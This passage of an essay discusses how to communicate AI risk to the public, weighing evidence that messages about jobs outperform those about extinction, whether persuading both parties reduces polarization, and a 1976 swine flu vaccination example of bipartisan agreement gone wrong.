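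Other evidence supports beginning with everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, across demographic groups, messages about jobs and children were the strongest and those about existential risk the weakest. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, a survey by Anthropic found that 64 per cent of respondents worried about job losses but only 27 per cent about misaligned AI acting on its own. But people who respond to a message about jobs have not necessarily changed their minds about extinction, and the message could win support for retraining schemes or automation taxes that would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

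### Whether persuading both sides is depolarizing

A message that persuades both sides does not necessarily bring them closer together. If a campaign raised concern about extinction by 10 points among both liberals and conservatives, the 17-point gap that YouGov found in September 2026 would remain. The gap would close if either conservatives became as worried as liberals or liberals became as calm as conservatives, so depolarization in this sense favours neither side of the argument about risk.

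Campaigners may not need to narrow disagreement to win. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55 and 77 per cent of adults in five national polls that year thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post, garrison (2026) argues that a partisan who adopts an already popular position gains support without making the position look worse. The post gives the example of right-wing users who said they disliked Bernie Sanders but agreed with his opposition to a brand of surveillance camera.

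That may hold for some issues, but the examples were chosen to support the argument. In one counterexample, the Clinton administration's 1997 campaign for a climate treaty drove strong Republicans away. The AI polls measure a general wish for caution, and people who want caution may not support a candidate's specific plan.

Agreement is also not always an improvement. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an American army base killed a soldier, President Gerald Ford, a Republican, proposed vaccinating the whole country, and a Democratic Congress quickly funded the plan. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable given what officials knew, but support from both parties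 did not make an epidemic any more likely. If the risk from AI is overstated, persuading both parties of it could likewise lead to costly laws that neither has a reason to question. It would be worse to reassure both parties about AI if the risk is understated.

Kahan and colleagues offer a standard for judging communication that doesn't require knowing how large the risk is. They say communication should help people with different values consider evidence with an open mind, whatever they conclude. By that standard, it was not a failure that egalitarian communitarians became more doubtful about the climate article while hierarchical individualists became less doubtful.

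But two groups can also converge on a middle position even when the evidence clearly favours one of them. Researchers could check for this by asking people who fear AI and people who don't to rate a mixture of sound and flawed studies, some alarming and some reassuring. A good method would make both groups better at telling sound studies from flawed ones, as well as bringing their ratings closer together.
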